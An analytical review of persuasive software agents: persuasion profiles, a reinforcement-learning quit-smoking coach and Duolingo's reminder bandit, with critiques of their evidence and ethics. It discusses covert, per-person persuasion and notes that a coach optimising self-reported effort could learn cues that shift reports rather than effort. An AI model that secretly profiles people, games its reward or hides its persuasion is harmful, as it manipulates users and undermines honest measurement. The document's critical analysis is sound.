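Even with the tables filled in, the study would have compared only persuasion with no persuasion. If the PTA had produced better results, the reason could have been that pupils enjoy a talkative character more than a quiet one. To find out whether the learner model and the selection rule add anything, researchers would need a second comparison group whose molecule displays the same cues at random moments. If those pupils did just as well, the six factors and the map would be unnecessary.

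### Evidence from other educational agents

No controlled trial of the PTA with school pupils appears to have followed. Chen, Yu and colleagues, including Lim and Shen, apply the idea to older people instead. They suggest that those who have lost family, work or friends might regain a sense of purpose by teaching an agent.

Other research supports parts of the design. Ternblad, Haake and Tärning write in *I will help you, but will you help me?* that pupils seem to try harder and persist longer when someone else needs their help. In an educational maths game, pupils also gave more encouragement to an agent that expressed doubt about its own ability than to a confident one. This is the best available support for a sad molecule, although an agent that says it finds maths hard is quite different from one that cries when a pupil walks away.

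More effort does not always mean more learning. Månsson, Haake and Gulz (2017), in *Protégé Effect and Perceived Intelligence in a Virtual Pedagogical Agent Software*, found no correlation between the strength of the protégé effect and pupils' scores on a knowledge test. One such result is weak evidence that no link exists, but it is a reason not to treat a pupil's concern for the agent as a substitute for a test.

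Being needed can also be stressful. In one experiment, 96 people learned an economics concept with an agent acting as a tutee, a peer or a challenger, or in a control condition. Learners with the tutee put in the most mental effort but also felt high pressure. Those with the peer were more absorbed and interested, while the challenger encouraged critical thinking with only moderate pressure. A designer who mainly wants pupils to enjoy a topic might therefore do better with a peer than with a character that needs help. If a tutee's requests for help already create pressure, making it cry could add to that pressure.

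The character's appearance involves a similar trade-off. *From Robots to Creatures* (2025), a study of lessons in virtual reality, found that cute creatures increased students' motivation but also distracted them somewhat, while students considered a flying robot the most credible. In the ELM's terms, the same cute appearance can raise motivation and lower ability. The PTA's map has no arrow for this effect. The map includes the rabbit as a distraction but not the molecule, although the molecule's messages also interrupt the pupil.

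In the most useful recent comparison, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave adults the same facts and arguments about sustainability as an essay, a conversation with a chatbot or a text-based game. The chatbot did best on participants' own ratings and made the topic seem more important to them. People who played the game reported learning less than people who read the essay, yet scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later. If the researchers had relied on interviews, as the PTA's designers did, they would have concluded that the essay taught people more than the game.

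## Persuasion profiles: learning which cue works on which person

From about 2010, Maurits Kaptein of Eindhoven University of Technology, Dean Eckles of Stanford University and several colleagues developed software that records whether its persuasion cues work. From these records it builds a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well each kind of cue works on a particular person. The Persuasive Teachable Agent, by contrast, keeps no record of whether its tears work.

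Kaptein and Eckles explain persuasion profiles through the example of a customer buying Christmas presents from an online bookshop, in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, a chapter of *Persuasive Technology* (Ploug, Hasle and Oinas-Kukkonen, 2010). Some of the books are recommended by famous authors, some are bestsellers and some are on special offer. The customer spends longer looking at the recommended books and usually buys one. After enough visits, the shop can estimate that authority works better on this customer than popularity or scarcity, even if the customer has never noticed this preference.

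Fogg had used the term "persuasion profiling" in lectures since 2004. Kaptein and Eckles adopted it partly because they wanted a term that would worry readers a little.

### Adapting the means or the end

Most personalised services adapt the end, meaning what they offer each person. The music service Pandora, for example, estimates which songs a listener will enjoy and plays those. Software can instead adapt the means, keeping the goal fixed and changing the reason it gives. It might show two customers the same book but tell one that experts recommend it and the other that it has almost sold out, both of which may be true.

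Human salespeople have long adapted their pitch to the buyer. Kaptein and Eckles describe a used-car dealer who tells one buyer that friends will admire a wreck and tells another that the same wreck is one of the safest cars on the road.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of knowledge differ in how widely they can be used. Knowing a person's taste in novels is little help to an exercise coach, but knowing their weakness for expert advice might be useful to the coach, the bookshop and anyone else with something to promote.

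### Questionnaires and behaviour

A designer can fill in a profile by asking people about themselves or by watching what they do. *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, a 2015 paper, calls these methods explicit and implicit personalisation. The paper is more a design guide than a comparison of the two methods. It sets out four design requirements and shows how three systems used in the field met them.

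In another chapter of the 2010 volume, Kaptein, Lacroix and Saini describe an early questionnaire with seven statements, such as "I always follow advice from my general practitioner". They emailed it to 1,933 people in an office park, and 516 completed it. Four statements concerned authority and three concerned scarcity, but the researchers averaged them into one score for overall "persuadability". The scale's reliability was rather low (0.65), which they attributed to combining the two kinds of statement.

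The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale is a questionnaire that measures a person's response to each influence principle separately. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, de Ruyter, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2012) validated the scale with 215 people, then tested it in a trial where 73 people received text messages for two weeks that used Cialdini's principles to encourage them to snack less. Some people received messages that matched their scores, some received messages that went against their scores, and some received random ones. Snacking fell most among those who received matched messages.

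This is a better test than any the PTA received because it has a random group. But the 73 people were spread over several conditions, so the groups were small, and two weeks is a short time to study a snacking habit.

An agent can use a questionnaire before it has sent anything. The person can also see that they are being measured and can decline to answer. However, people may not know what sways them. Observing their behaviour avoids that problem, but the agent has to make several attempts, some of them bad, before it learns much.

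Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, found that questionnaires on need for cognition and the "Big Five" personality traits helped predict how students responded to cues, but large differences remained that could be seen only in students' repeated responses. Some students responded well to one kind of cue and badly to another, which also counts against using a single persuadability score.

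### How the profile learns

*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) gives three requirements for a system that learns from behaviour. It must recognise the same person each time, have several ways to pursue the same goal, and detect whether an attempt succeeded. The last is difficult. If a coach recommends a thirty-minute run and the user runs for twenty minutes fourteen hours later, the message may have partly worked or had no effect.

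Suppose that success is a simple yes or no. The obvious estimate is the share of messages that have worked on this person, but after one failure that share is zero, which is too harsh a verdict on one ignored email. The program therefore starts from the average for everyone and moves away from it as evidence about the individual comes in:

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times the person has received this kind of cue, k is the number of times it worked, and μ is the average success rate among other people. M sets the weight of that average. If M is 10, the average counts for as much as ten messages to this person.

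Suppose an expert's endorsement works 60 percent of the time on average, a popularity message ("thousands have joined") works 50 percent of the time, and M is set at 10. A new user ignores three endorsements in a row, so the program switches to popularity messages, and three out of four succeed.

| Stage | Expert endorsement | Popularity message |
|---|---|---|
| No messages yet | 6/10 = 0.60 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
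| Three endorsements, all ignored | 6/13 = 0.46 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Four popularity messages, three successful | 6/13 = 0.46 | 8/14 = 0.57 |

The endorsement is still the better cue for the population, but the popularity message is now the better bet for this user.

M matters as much here as the arrow weights did in the PTA. With M at 100, the final estimates would be 0.58 for the endorsement and 0.51 for the popularity message, and the program would keep showing expert endorsements to somebody who has ignored every one. With M at 1, a single ignored endorsement would cut the endorsement's estimate to 0.30. The right value depends on how much people differ, which a designer can estimate from data.

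An agent that always picked the cue with the highest estimate could also get stuck on the wrong one. A user who ignored three endorsements may just have had a busy week. The agent therefore needs to explore by sometimes trying a cue that looks second best.

Kaptein and van Halteren use randomized probability matching. The program represents its uncertainty about each cue as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. The curve's shape is set by two numbers that work like counts of successes and failures, including those borrowed from the average. By the end of the example, they are 6 and 7 for the endorsement and 8 and 6 for the popularity message. Before each message, the program draws one random value from each curve and sends the cue with the higher draw. A cue with a short record has a wide curve, so its draws vary widely and the program still sends it sometimes.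 In the example, the endorsement would win a little over a quarter of the time. As evidence accumulates, the curves narrow and the program sends the weaker cue less often.

### The email trial

Kaptein and van Halteren tested this method in a commercial fitness service. Its customers carried a small activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who had not uploaded for three days received an email reminder, and another followed after six days. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded within 24 hours of opening it.

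The reminders could include a line appealing to authority ("Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads"), scarcity or popularity. Over six months in 2011, 1,129 users received one of four treatments. The first group got the standard email with no cue. The second always got the authority message, which 80 people in a pretest had rated the most motivating. The program chose the cue at random for the third group and used a persuasion profile to choose it for the fourth.

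| Treatment | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard email | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority message | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random choice | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Persuasion profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard email had the highest success rate. Kaptein and van Halteren nevertheless conclude that adaptation makes the system more effective, based on how quickly the reminders lost their effect. Later reminders worked less well than earlier ones in every group, but in their statistical model the decline was slower with a persuasion profile than with the standard email (p = 0.017) or the authority message (p = 0.006). They acknowledge that it was not significantly slower than with random choice (p = 0.13).

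Only the comparison with random choice tests the profile, because users in the first two groups kept getting the same one or two messages, while users in the other two groups got a mixture. People may tire more slowly of varied emails. The two groups with varied messages also had the lowest dropout, which fits this explanation, although the differences among the four groups were not significant (p = 0.15).

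The program also had very little data to learn from. The average user received about nine reminders, divided among four kinds of message, so the program saw each kind only two or three times per person. Its starting estimates, which came from the pretest ratings, were 0.39 to 0.52, far too high when only about a quarter of reminders succeeded. These estimates also carried little weight. The published settings imply an M of about 1.5, so one ignored authority message would cut that estimate from 0.52 to 0.31. When a profile has so little data and changes this much after one response, choosing messages by it is not far from choosing at random.

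The trial did find that users differed in which principles worked on them (p = 0.006), so a longer trial might have shown a benefit from learning which ones worked on each user. Another randomized trial, in a health-promotion programme, found that adaptive persuasion improved people's attitudes toward the messages but did not necessarily change their behaviour over the longer term.

### What a wrong cue costs

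Several studies suggest that the wrong cue can be worse than no cue, so a crude agent may do harm as well as waste messages.

*Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* reports an experiment in which 179 students rated science-fiction novels that came with short reasons why they had been selected, such as "Over a million copies sold!". Mentioning a book's popularity raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41 percent of the students. Kaptein and Eckles think this figure is too high because each individual estimate is noisy. By a stricter standard, 23 students (13 percent) clearly liked a book less when they learned it was popular. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three weekly sessions. Individual differences persisted across the weeks, so passing moods cannot explain most of them.

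Kaptein, Lacroix and Saini found some evidence outside the laboratory. They emailed invitations to a lunchtime walk to the office workers who had scored in the top and bottom quarters on the seven-item questionnaire. Half of the emails were plain, and half added appeals to authority, scarcity and popularity. Among high scorers, 30 percent clicked on the invitation when it included these appeals, compared with 14 percent when it was plain. Low scorers clicked about equally often on both versions.

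When the researchers repeated the invitation, 7 percent of the low scorers who got the plain email signed up, and none of those who got the cues did. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that cues drive low scorers away. The percentages work out to four people out of 57 and none out of 74, and in the first round low scorers had signed up slightly more often with the cues than without them.

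An agent that sends every cue at once, to avoid choosing among them, may persuade less than one that sends only the strongest cue. In *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance* (Kaptein and Duplinsky, 2013), 44 students imagined surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked twelve items by usefulness. They then received identical advice on improving their rankings, supposedly from an Arctic survival expert, from other students, or from both. The score for how far they moved toward the advice averaged 23.6 with the expert alone, 9.3 with the other students alone, and about 17 with both.

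The gap between 23.6 and 9.3 is very large for a change of label, but it shows the effect of a cue that is wrong for the situation. In a pretest, 144 out of 145 people preferred the expert. The harm from adding the weaker source is less certain because each group had only 10 to 12 students. In a second experiment with two equally trusted sources, combining them when they agreed had no significant effect.

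Kaptein and Duplinsky also ran search advertisements for an online study. Advertisements with one cue drew clicks from 0.36 percent of viewers, and those with three cues drew clicks from 0.18 percent. Three appeals in one short advertisement are harder to read, which could account for some of the difference. Still, none of these tests showed a benefit from combining cues, so an agent has to choose which cue to use.

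### A profile that can serve any goal

Later in the bookshop story, the shop sells the customer's profile to a political party, which sends the customer a leaflet full of endorsements from commentators and retired politicians. A neighbour's leaflet from the same party stresses that everyone in the area is voting for it. The customer never agreed to any of this and has no reason to suspect it.

A persuasion profile built for one purpose can be used for another if people's responses to cues have a property that Kaptein and Eckles call end-independence. This means that a person who responds to authority more than most people do in one setting also does so in others, even if authority doesn't work equally well for selling books and winning votes. If this is true, a company can build a profile for a harmless purpose and somebody else can use it for a purpose its designers never considered. Kaptein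 and Eckles expect a market in profiles to develop, and ask whether people will be able to see their own profiles or take them to another service.

How far persuasion profiles transfer from one goal to another is still an open question in this research. In 2010, Kaptein and Eckles thought it plausible that profiles would be end-independent, meaning that a profile learned for one goal would also work for others, partly because need for cognition predicts responses to messages on many topics. Their later experiments showed that responses are stable over several weeks, but every message concerned a book. None of these studies tested whether a profile learned from selling books would work for a different goal, such as winning a vote.

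An exercise coach that explores, sometimes sending a second-best message to learn about its user, may coach better in the end. But if the company also sells profiles, it has a reason to make them more valuable by continuing to experiment after the user has stopped benefiting, even though this makes the coaching worse.

Kaptein and Eckles do not conclude that profiling is wrong, and they argue that refusing to adapt to users can also be a moral failure. In their example, John dislikes authority, but his exercise app keeps passing on a doctor's recommendations, and after three weeks he exercises less than before. They apply a test by Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), which holds designers responsible for bad outcomes that they could reasonably have predicted. The app's designers could not have known about John, but they could have predicted that some users would react this way.

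That is a good argument for adapting to John, but it does not justify doing so in secret or selling the results. A simpler remedy is to let John turn the doctor off.

### Disclosure and consent

A shop that recommends books benefits from telling customers that it chose the books for them. An agent that adapts its persuasion cues to each person has less reason to disclose this. According to the ELM, peripheral cues work best on people who are not thinking hard, and a message like "we are showing you an expert because you tend to obey experts" is likely to make people think harder, which would weaken the cue.

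Two studies in *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos, 2011) found that disclosing the intent to persuade could reduce compliance and that involving users in the choice of strategy could increase it.

The first result gives companies a commercial reason to keep their profiles secret. It also exposes a weakness in one of Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's principles, that designers should disclose their methods unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. If a profile works mainly because people don't know about it, its designers can claim this exception almost every time.

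Stock, Guerini and Pianesi (2016), in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, cite the same result to argue that informing users would not settle the moral concerns. They infer that designers need to know which strategies people find acceptable in which circumstances. But losing the persuasive effect is a weak reason to withhold information. Someone who stops complying after learning how a message works has made good use of the information, and someone who consents without it has agreed to much less than it appears.

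The second result suggests an alternative to secret profiling, but only when the user shares the agent's goal. A person who wants to snack less could choose between expert advice, news of what others are doing and reminders of their own promises. The agent would learn much of what it could from a secret profile, and the person would know about it. Someone who agrees to let a snacking coach use this profile has not agreed to let a political party have it, so each new use would need consent.

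### Profiling since then

Profiling moved into business early. By 2013 Kaptein was also co-founder and chief scientist of a company called Science Rockstars, according to the author note in his paper with Duplinsky. *The ethics of digital persuasion* (2025), an article for managers from the Swiss business school IMD, describes psychological profiling and behaviour modification as more accessible than ever and warns that misuse of data is eroding consumers' trust. Wider access doesn't make profiles accurate, and the email trial suggests that even a working profile may add little to a random choice. The range of available cues has changed more clearly. The fitness service had six persuasive lines that researchers had written in advance, whereas a language model can write a new message for each recipient.

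IMD recommends that companies adopt Apple's "Evil Steve" test, in which a company considers, roughly, whether it would still be comfortable holding its data if someone with bad intentions took over. A persuasion profile does badly on this test even when a well-meaning exercise coach compiles it, because the new owner could use it unchanged.

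## A quit-smoking coach that plans its persuasion over several sessions

A persuasion profile helps a program pick the cue most likely to work now, but it doesn't account for how the cue affects the person later. Nagging someone into one workout may make them less willing to do the next, while a message that has little effect today may make next week's message more effective.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a coach for smokers that tries to account for how persuasion now affects later attempts. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) explains the idea with the example of Janine, who wants her friend Martha to exercise. Martha has no running shoes. Janine could persuade her to take a walk today or tell her how to buy shoes. The advice about shoes may produce no exercise this week, but it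 makes later suggestions to go running much more likely to succeed.

The coach, a text chatbot called Sam, asks about the smoker's state before each message. Under one version of its selection rule, Sam plans ahead as Janine does.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

Sam's learner model is based on COM-B, a model of behaviour from the Behaviour Change Wheel, which Michie, van Stralen and West developed in 2011. As *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* summarises it, a behaviour (B) happens only if a person has the capability (C) and the opportunity (O) to do it, and more motivation (M) to do it than to do something else. Capability can be physical or psychological, and the psychological kind includes knowledge. Opportunity can be physical or social. Motivation can be reflective, as in plans and beliefs, or automatic, as in cravings.

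Like Fogg's model, COM-B concerns whether people act, not how they think about a message. The Delft group equates Fogg's "ability" with capability and his "prompt" with opportunity. The match is loose because Fogg counts time and money as part of ability, whereas COM-B would count them as opportunity.

COM-B also describes a loop in which capability, opportunity and motivation influence behaviour, and behaviour then changes all three. A smoker who completes one small task may feel more capable of the next, which gives the coach a reason to plan ahead.

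### From ten questions to one message

A session with Sam takes five to eight minutes, and the next invitation comes about two days later. Sam proposes a small activity that prepares the person for quitting, such as writing down their reasons to stop smoking and ranking them. Half of the 24 activities are about exercise, which may make quitting easier.

Sam then asks ten questions. Seven come from a COM-B questionnaire, such as whether the person knows why the activity is important. The other three cover the person's confidence and whether they see themselves as a smoker and as physically active.

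Ten answers on five-point scales would give far too many combinations to learn from, so the program turns each answer into a 1 if it is at or above the average and a 0 if it is below. It then keeps the three questions that most affect its forecasts, which gives eight possible states. The planning version kept "it would be a good thing to do this", "I can do this" and "I know why this is important". None of these is about opportunity, so the planner would not detect that Martha has no shoes. A 0 also means only that an answer was below the average for the participants, who had all signed up for a study about preparing to quit.

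Sam has five options. It can cite experts (authority), cite people like the user (consensus), or point out that the activity fits the user's decision to quit (commitment). It can also ask the user to write a plan of the form "If (situation), then I will (do activity)", or add no persuasion.

The group knew from the ELM that attitudes based on careful thought should last longer, so Sam follows each of the first three cues with a question. After a commitment message, it asks how the activity matches the user's decision to quit, which invites thought about the activity. After an authority message, it asks which other experts the user respects would agree, which may prompt a lot of thought, but mostly about experts.

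In the next session, Sam asks how much effort the person put into the activity, from 0 to 10, and converts the answer into a reward between −1 and 1. An average effort gives a reward of 0. If the average is 5.5, an effort of 8 gives 0.56 and an effort of 3 gives −0.45.

The program learns from these rewards by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding which actions lead to the most reward over time. It treats the coaching as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The program estimates the rewards and probabilities from its records. If 20 people in one state received an authority message and 5 of them were in the highest state at the next session, it estimates the probability of that move as 0.25.

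The value of sending cue *a* to a person in state *s* is then:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.85 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R is the average reward from this cue in this state, P is the probability that the person will be in state s′ next time, and V(s′) is the value of s′ if the program sends the best cue from then on. The sum runs over all eight states. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing.

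The discount factor of 0.85 makes a reward one session away count for 85 percent as much as the same reward now, and a reward five sessions away for 44 percent. The group chose this value because early failures might make people stop listening or drop out.

A Markov decision process assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Sam's planner therefore can't distinguish between sending someone their first appeal to experts and sending their fourth.

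### Why a planner may send the weaker cue

An invented example with two states shows how planning changes which cue the coach chooses. In the low-motivation state, cue A gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and moves the person to the high-motivation state with probability 0.2. Cue B gives an immediate reward of 0.4 but moves them there with probability 0.6. The high-motivation state gives a reward of 0.9 per session, and after each session the person stays in it with probability 0.8 or returns to the low-motivation state.

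A program that considers only the current session sends A. If the planner always uses A in the low state, the values of the two states, L and H, satisfy:

L = 0.5 + 0.85 × (0.2H + 0.8L)

H = 0.9 + 0.85 × (0.8H + 0.2L)

The solution is L ≈ 4.26 and H ≈ 5.07. With B, the first equation becomes L = 0.4 + 0.85 × (0.6H + 0.4L), which gives L ≈ 4.71 and H ≈ 5.32. The planner therefore sends B, even though its effect today is weaker. B's total expected reward is already higher after two sessions, with 0.4 and 0.7 compared with 0.5 and 0.58 for A.

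The exact discount factor hardly matters in this example, because B is the better choice at any value above about 0.45. The estimated probabilities matter more, because A would be better if B's true chance of moving someone into the high state were below about 0.34. Sam's planner learned from 516 records spread over 40 combinations of state and cue, or about 13 per combination. A rate of 0.6 in 13 cases is compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.34 to 0.81.

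The group checked whether 516 records were enough by drawing random samples of that size from the 2,366 records they eventually had. The cues that looked best in these samples were on average only slightly worse than the best cues in the full data. This suggests that a wrong choice does little harm, but it may also mean that the cues differ little in effectiveness.

### Four versions of Sam

In May and June 2021, the group recruited daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit, through a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 2,366 records came from 671 people. Sam chose cues at random in the first two sessions. After that, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four selection rules:

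1. Send the cue with the best average result, which turned out to be commitment every time.
2. Send the cue with the best average result in the person's current state.
3. Plan ahead, using the calculation above.
4. Plan ahead, but give more weight to records from people with a similar personality and a similar readiness to exercise.

The third rule could be written as a table of eight entries, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Someone who thought the activity was a good idea but doubted their ability and didn't know why it was important got an appeal to experts. Someone who didn't think it was a good idea, but felt able to do it and knew why it was important, got no persuasion.

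These are the average efforts people reported for the activities from each session:

| Selection rule | Session 1 (random cue) | Session 2 (random cue) | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best on average | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| 2. Best in current state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| 3. Planning | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| 4. Planning, similar people | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

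The main hypothesis was that each added element would make Sam more effective. The analysis gave a probability of 0.39 that more complex rules produced a larger increase in effort once they were switched on, so this was slightly less likely than not. The probability was 0.70 for a larger rise between sessions 3 and 4, and 0.67 for a larger rise in how motivating people found the sessions. The scale the group used labels both of these "not worth betting on".

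Albers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adding elements is effective, especially in later sessions and for people who found the activities useful. They have some reason to look at the later sessions, because a planner that accepts less effort now for more later should start behind the other rules and then overtake them. The third rule did this, rising from 5.32 to 5.88. Its effects were also measured in only two sessions, although its calculation assumed an endless series. But the fourth rule also plans ahead, and it ended with the lowest effort of all. The gap between 5.88 and the 5.59 from always sending commitment is about a tenth of a standard deviation. With some 130 people per group, chance would produce a gap at least that large around four times in ten.

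The result looks stronger among participants with high involvement, meaning those who found the activities useful. In this subgroup, the probability that more complex rules led to a larger increase between sessions 3 and 4 was 0.96, but the probability of a larger increase over the random sessions was only 0.20. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and they measured involvement after the last session, when Sam's messages could already have affected it.

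The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference between two rules, and the researchers conclude that message-choosing algorithms have a small impact on behaviour. They note that in the earlier snacking trial by Kaptein's group, a matched message beat a random one by just 0.08 snacks a day.

By comparison, people with high involvement reported 2.84 points more effort than people with low involvement, about ten times the largest gap between selection rules in that session. Some of this difference may arise because people tend to find an activity more involving after they have worked hard at it. Even so, the researchers suggest that a coach might do better to adapt the activity it proposes than the message promoting it.

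The data can also be used to test whether knowledge about cues transfers between goals, a question Kaptein and Eckles left open, although here the knowledge is about states, not individuals. The group calculated the best cue for each state from the smoking activities alone, the exercise activities alone and both together. For the planning rule, the smoking-only choices agreed with the combined ones at 0.36 and the exercise-only choices at 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only fair to moderate, even though the same people did both kinds of activity with the same coach. But much of the disagreement is probably noise, since two samples of 1,000 records from the same pool of under 1,200 smoking records agreed only at 0.56.

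### What looking ahead adds

In a second paper, *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) reanalysed the same records. They defined the state by whether people wanted to do the activity, felt they needed to, and had something to remind them of it. People who scored low on all three earned an average reward of −0.52, and people who scored high on all three earned 0.25. States were better predictors of effort than 31 stable traits, including personality and need for cognition. This suggests that a learner model needs more than a single questionnaire at the start.

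The researchers then simulated what would happen if Sam kept going. The simulation started with equal numbers of people in each state. After 20 messages under the best policy, 63 percent of them were in the best state. After 100 messages, the average reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 under random choice, and −0.13 under the worst policy.

These figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers used the same full set of records to compute the best policy and to simulate it. If a cue did well in some state by luck, the policy chose it and the simulation overestimated its effect each time the cue was used. The simulation also assumes that a cue works as well the fiftieth time as the first, though the researchers acknowledge that repetition may weaken it.

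*Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2025) gives the clearest measure of what planning contributes. In the study, 542 daily smokers talked to a similar coach called Mel. Mel's program proposes activities chosen to build six competencies that health experts consider important for quitting, such as practical skills and motivation. Of its 53 activities, 44 build competencies directly. The other nine are meant only to persuade the smoker that something is useful, such as being aware of the harm from smoking.

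A persuasive activity is cue B in its purest form, because it earns nothing now and can pay off only by changing the person's beliefs. The researchers removed parts of the model one at a time and simulated 1,000 people over five activities:

| What the program takes into account | Competencies built |
|---|---|
| Current state and all future states | 91% |
| The same, without future beliefs and energy | 90% |
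| Current state only | 89% |
| Current competencies only | 76% |
| Random choice | 54% |

Looking ahead added two percentage points, while knowing the person's current state added 35. None of the policies ever chose a persuasive activity. The nine activities did tend to shift beliefs in the intended direction, the largest by 1.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but this was not worth a session that could have gone to building a competency. The discount factor made little difference either, since the future counted for so little. (The percentages depend on a formula that multiplies effort by experts' ratings of each activity. Nobody tested the smokers' competencies.)

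Albers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*, brings this work together and concludes that considering current and future states increases smokers' effort and helps them build competencies. The evidence is good for current states, but for future states it consists of an uncertain rise in one session of the 2021 trial and a small gain in simulations.

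None of this shows that planning helps anyone stop smoking. The people who talked to Mel were smoking somewhat less eight weeks later, but Mel had picked their activities at random and there was no control group. The group's full app, Perfect Fit, combines a coach called Sam with a smartwatch and supports people through the quit itself. In *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit*, van Vliet, Meijer and colleagues (2026) gave the app to 100 Dutch smokers for about 16 weeks. Users were fairly satisfied with the app (2.79 out of 4) but close to neutral about the coach (−0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3). Some liked its anonymity, and others wanted a human who would hold them accountable. Everybody got the same app, so the study could not compare selection rules. Its results on smoking are due to be published separately.

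### Persuading people to become easier to persuade

The 2023 paper describes the ideal as moving people into a state where they are "more likely to be successfully persuaded again". That state consists of wanting to do the activities, feeling a need to do them and having a reminder, so for a smoker who wants to quit, the aim is mostly not sinister, though the phrase sounds that way out of context. Teachers and doctors also say things that they hope will make a person more receptive later.

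The calculation is a problem because it treats all ways of reaching a valuable state alike. Buying Martha shoes gives her a new option, and she can still decide to stay at home. Making her feel guilty about staying at home might increase her agreement with "I feel that I need to do the activity" just as much, and the planner would value both by the effort that follows. A user would also find it harder to object to a message chosen for its expected effect on a later one.

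Albers and colleagues also write that it may be unethical to choose a cue that works but lowers the person's confidence in their own abilities. They suggest restricting the program with rules learned from ethical examples or from experts' preferences, but they did not build this into Sam. Such restrictions would help only with harms that somebody has anticipated and that the program measures, and the second rule's state did not include whether people knew why an activity was important.

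Self-reported effort is also a weak point, for a different reason. Sam compliments people who report a lot of effort, which gives them a small incentive to exaggerate, and no one checks their reports. The group told participants that their pay did not depend on their answers, which removes the financial motive but not the social one. A program that maximises reported effort could also learn to favour cues that change the report rather than the effort itself. Commitment seems the most likely cue to do this, because someone whom Sam has reminded of their decision to quit may be embarrassed to admit two days later that they did nothing.

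The group argues that the alternatives to self-reports are worse. It may take years to establish whether somebody stays off cigarettes, and the result depends on much besides the coach. An app also cannot easily verify that a person has hung a no-smoking rule on the wall. The group suggests adding people's ratings of how motivating the sessions were, but those are self-reports too. A sensor could at least check some of the exercise activities.

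Finally, a program that maximises total results may do least for the people who respond worst. Sam doesn't need to ration its automated messages, which are nearly free, but it can still serve some people badly. In the simulation with the best policy, 7 percent of people were in the lowest state after 20 messages. The 2022 paper also suggests that Sam learned mainly from people who still thought it was useful, which could explain why the complex rules seemed to do worse for people with low involvement.

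*Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (Albers, Melo and colleagues, 2025) studied 679 smokers and vapers who used a software coach called Kai and had a 20 percent chance of getting a message from a human coach after each session. A message had little immediate effect, but people who had received one at some point put 0.39 points more effort into later activities. The researchers then simulated a service in which human coaches could write to only 35 percent of users a day. A program that maximised effort gave priority to the people who would benefit most, who tended to be those who were already doing well and wanted feedback.

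The paper calls even this standard model "value-laden" and shows that designers can make the program follow other principles by adding them to the reward. The program can then favour people who are struggling, have waited longest or most want feedback. These principles conflict, because people who were doing badly tended to want human feedback less and to gain less from it. Helping them first therefore reduced the total benefit and sent more messages to people who would rather not have them.

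The researchers do not recommend a particular balance, but they asked users for their views. On average, 449 participants gave 31 percent of the weight to the greatest benefit, 25 percent to those doing worst, 22 percent to equal treatment and only 9 percent to people's own wish for feedback. One participant wrote, "Help those first who need the most help, but also be equal."

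## Reminders and goodbyes: deployed apps that choose cues to keep people using them

The Delft group had a couple of thousand records of how smokers responded to its coach. Duolingo, the language-learning app, had the results of about 200 million practice reminders when it began building a program to choose them. A company with that much data can detect very small differences between messages, and with millions of users even a small improvement is worthwhile. The company also profits when people come back, so its goal may differ from the learner's.

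### How Duolingo chose a reminder

Duolingo writes its reminders in advance, many of them in the voice of its mascot, an owl called Duo. Its software used to pick one at random. In 2019 its engineers began building a program to pick the one most likely to get each learner to practise that day. Yancey and Settles (2020) published the method in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, and Duolingo's blog post *Hi, it’s Duo* explains it for ordinary users.

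A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns from the results, as Kaptein and van Halteren's program did with its fitness emails. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler also has to play the machines to find out which one pays best. Duolingo's bandit chooses among message templates, and a choice succeeds if the learner completes a lesson within two hours of the reminder.

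Duolingo's program pools the responses of many learners instead of building a profile of each person, as the fitness program did. It takes into account which messages a learner has seen and which ones make sense for them, but it doesn't estimate whether that learner is especially easy to shame or flatter.

An ordinary bandit algorithm is designed for options that are always available, but some reminders are available only at certain times or for certain learners. A message about a streak wager (a bet that the learner will keep practising daily) makes no sense to someone who has not made one, and Duolingo sends some messages only on Mondays. Yancey and Settles call an unavailable option "sleeping".

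Sleeping options also make it hard to compare messages fairly. A streak is the number of days in a row on which someone has practised, and people with long streaks usually practise whatever the owl sends them. A message written for them will therefore look more persuasive than it is. To correct for this, the program compares learners who received a message with learners who could have received it but got a different one:

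score = (r₁ − r₀) / r₀

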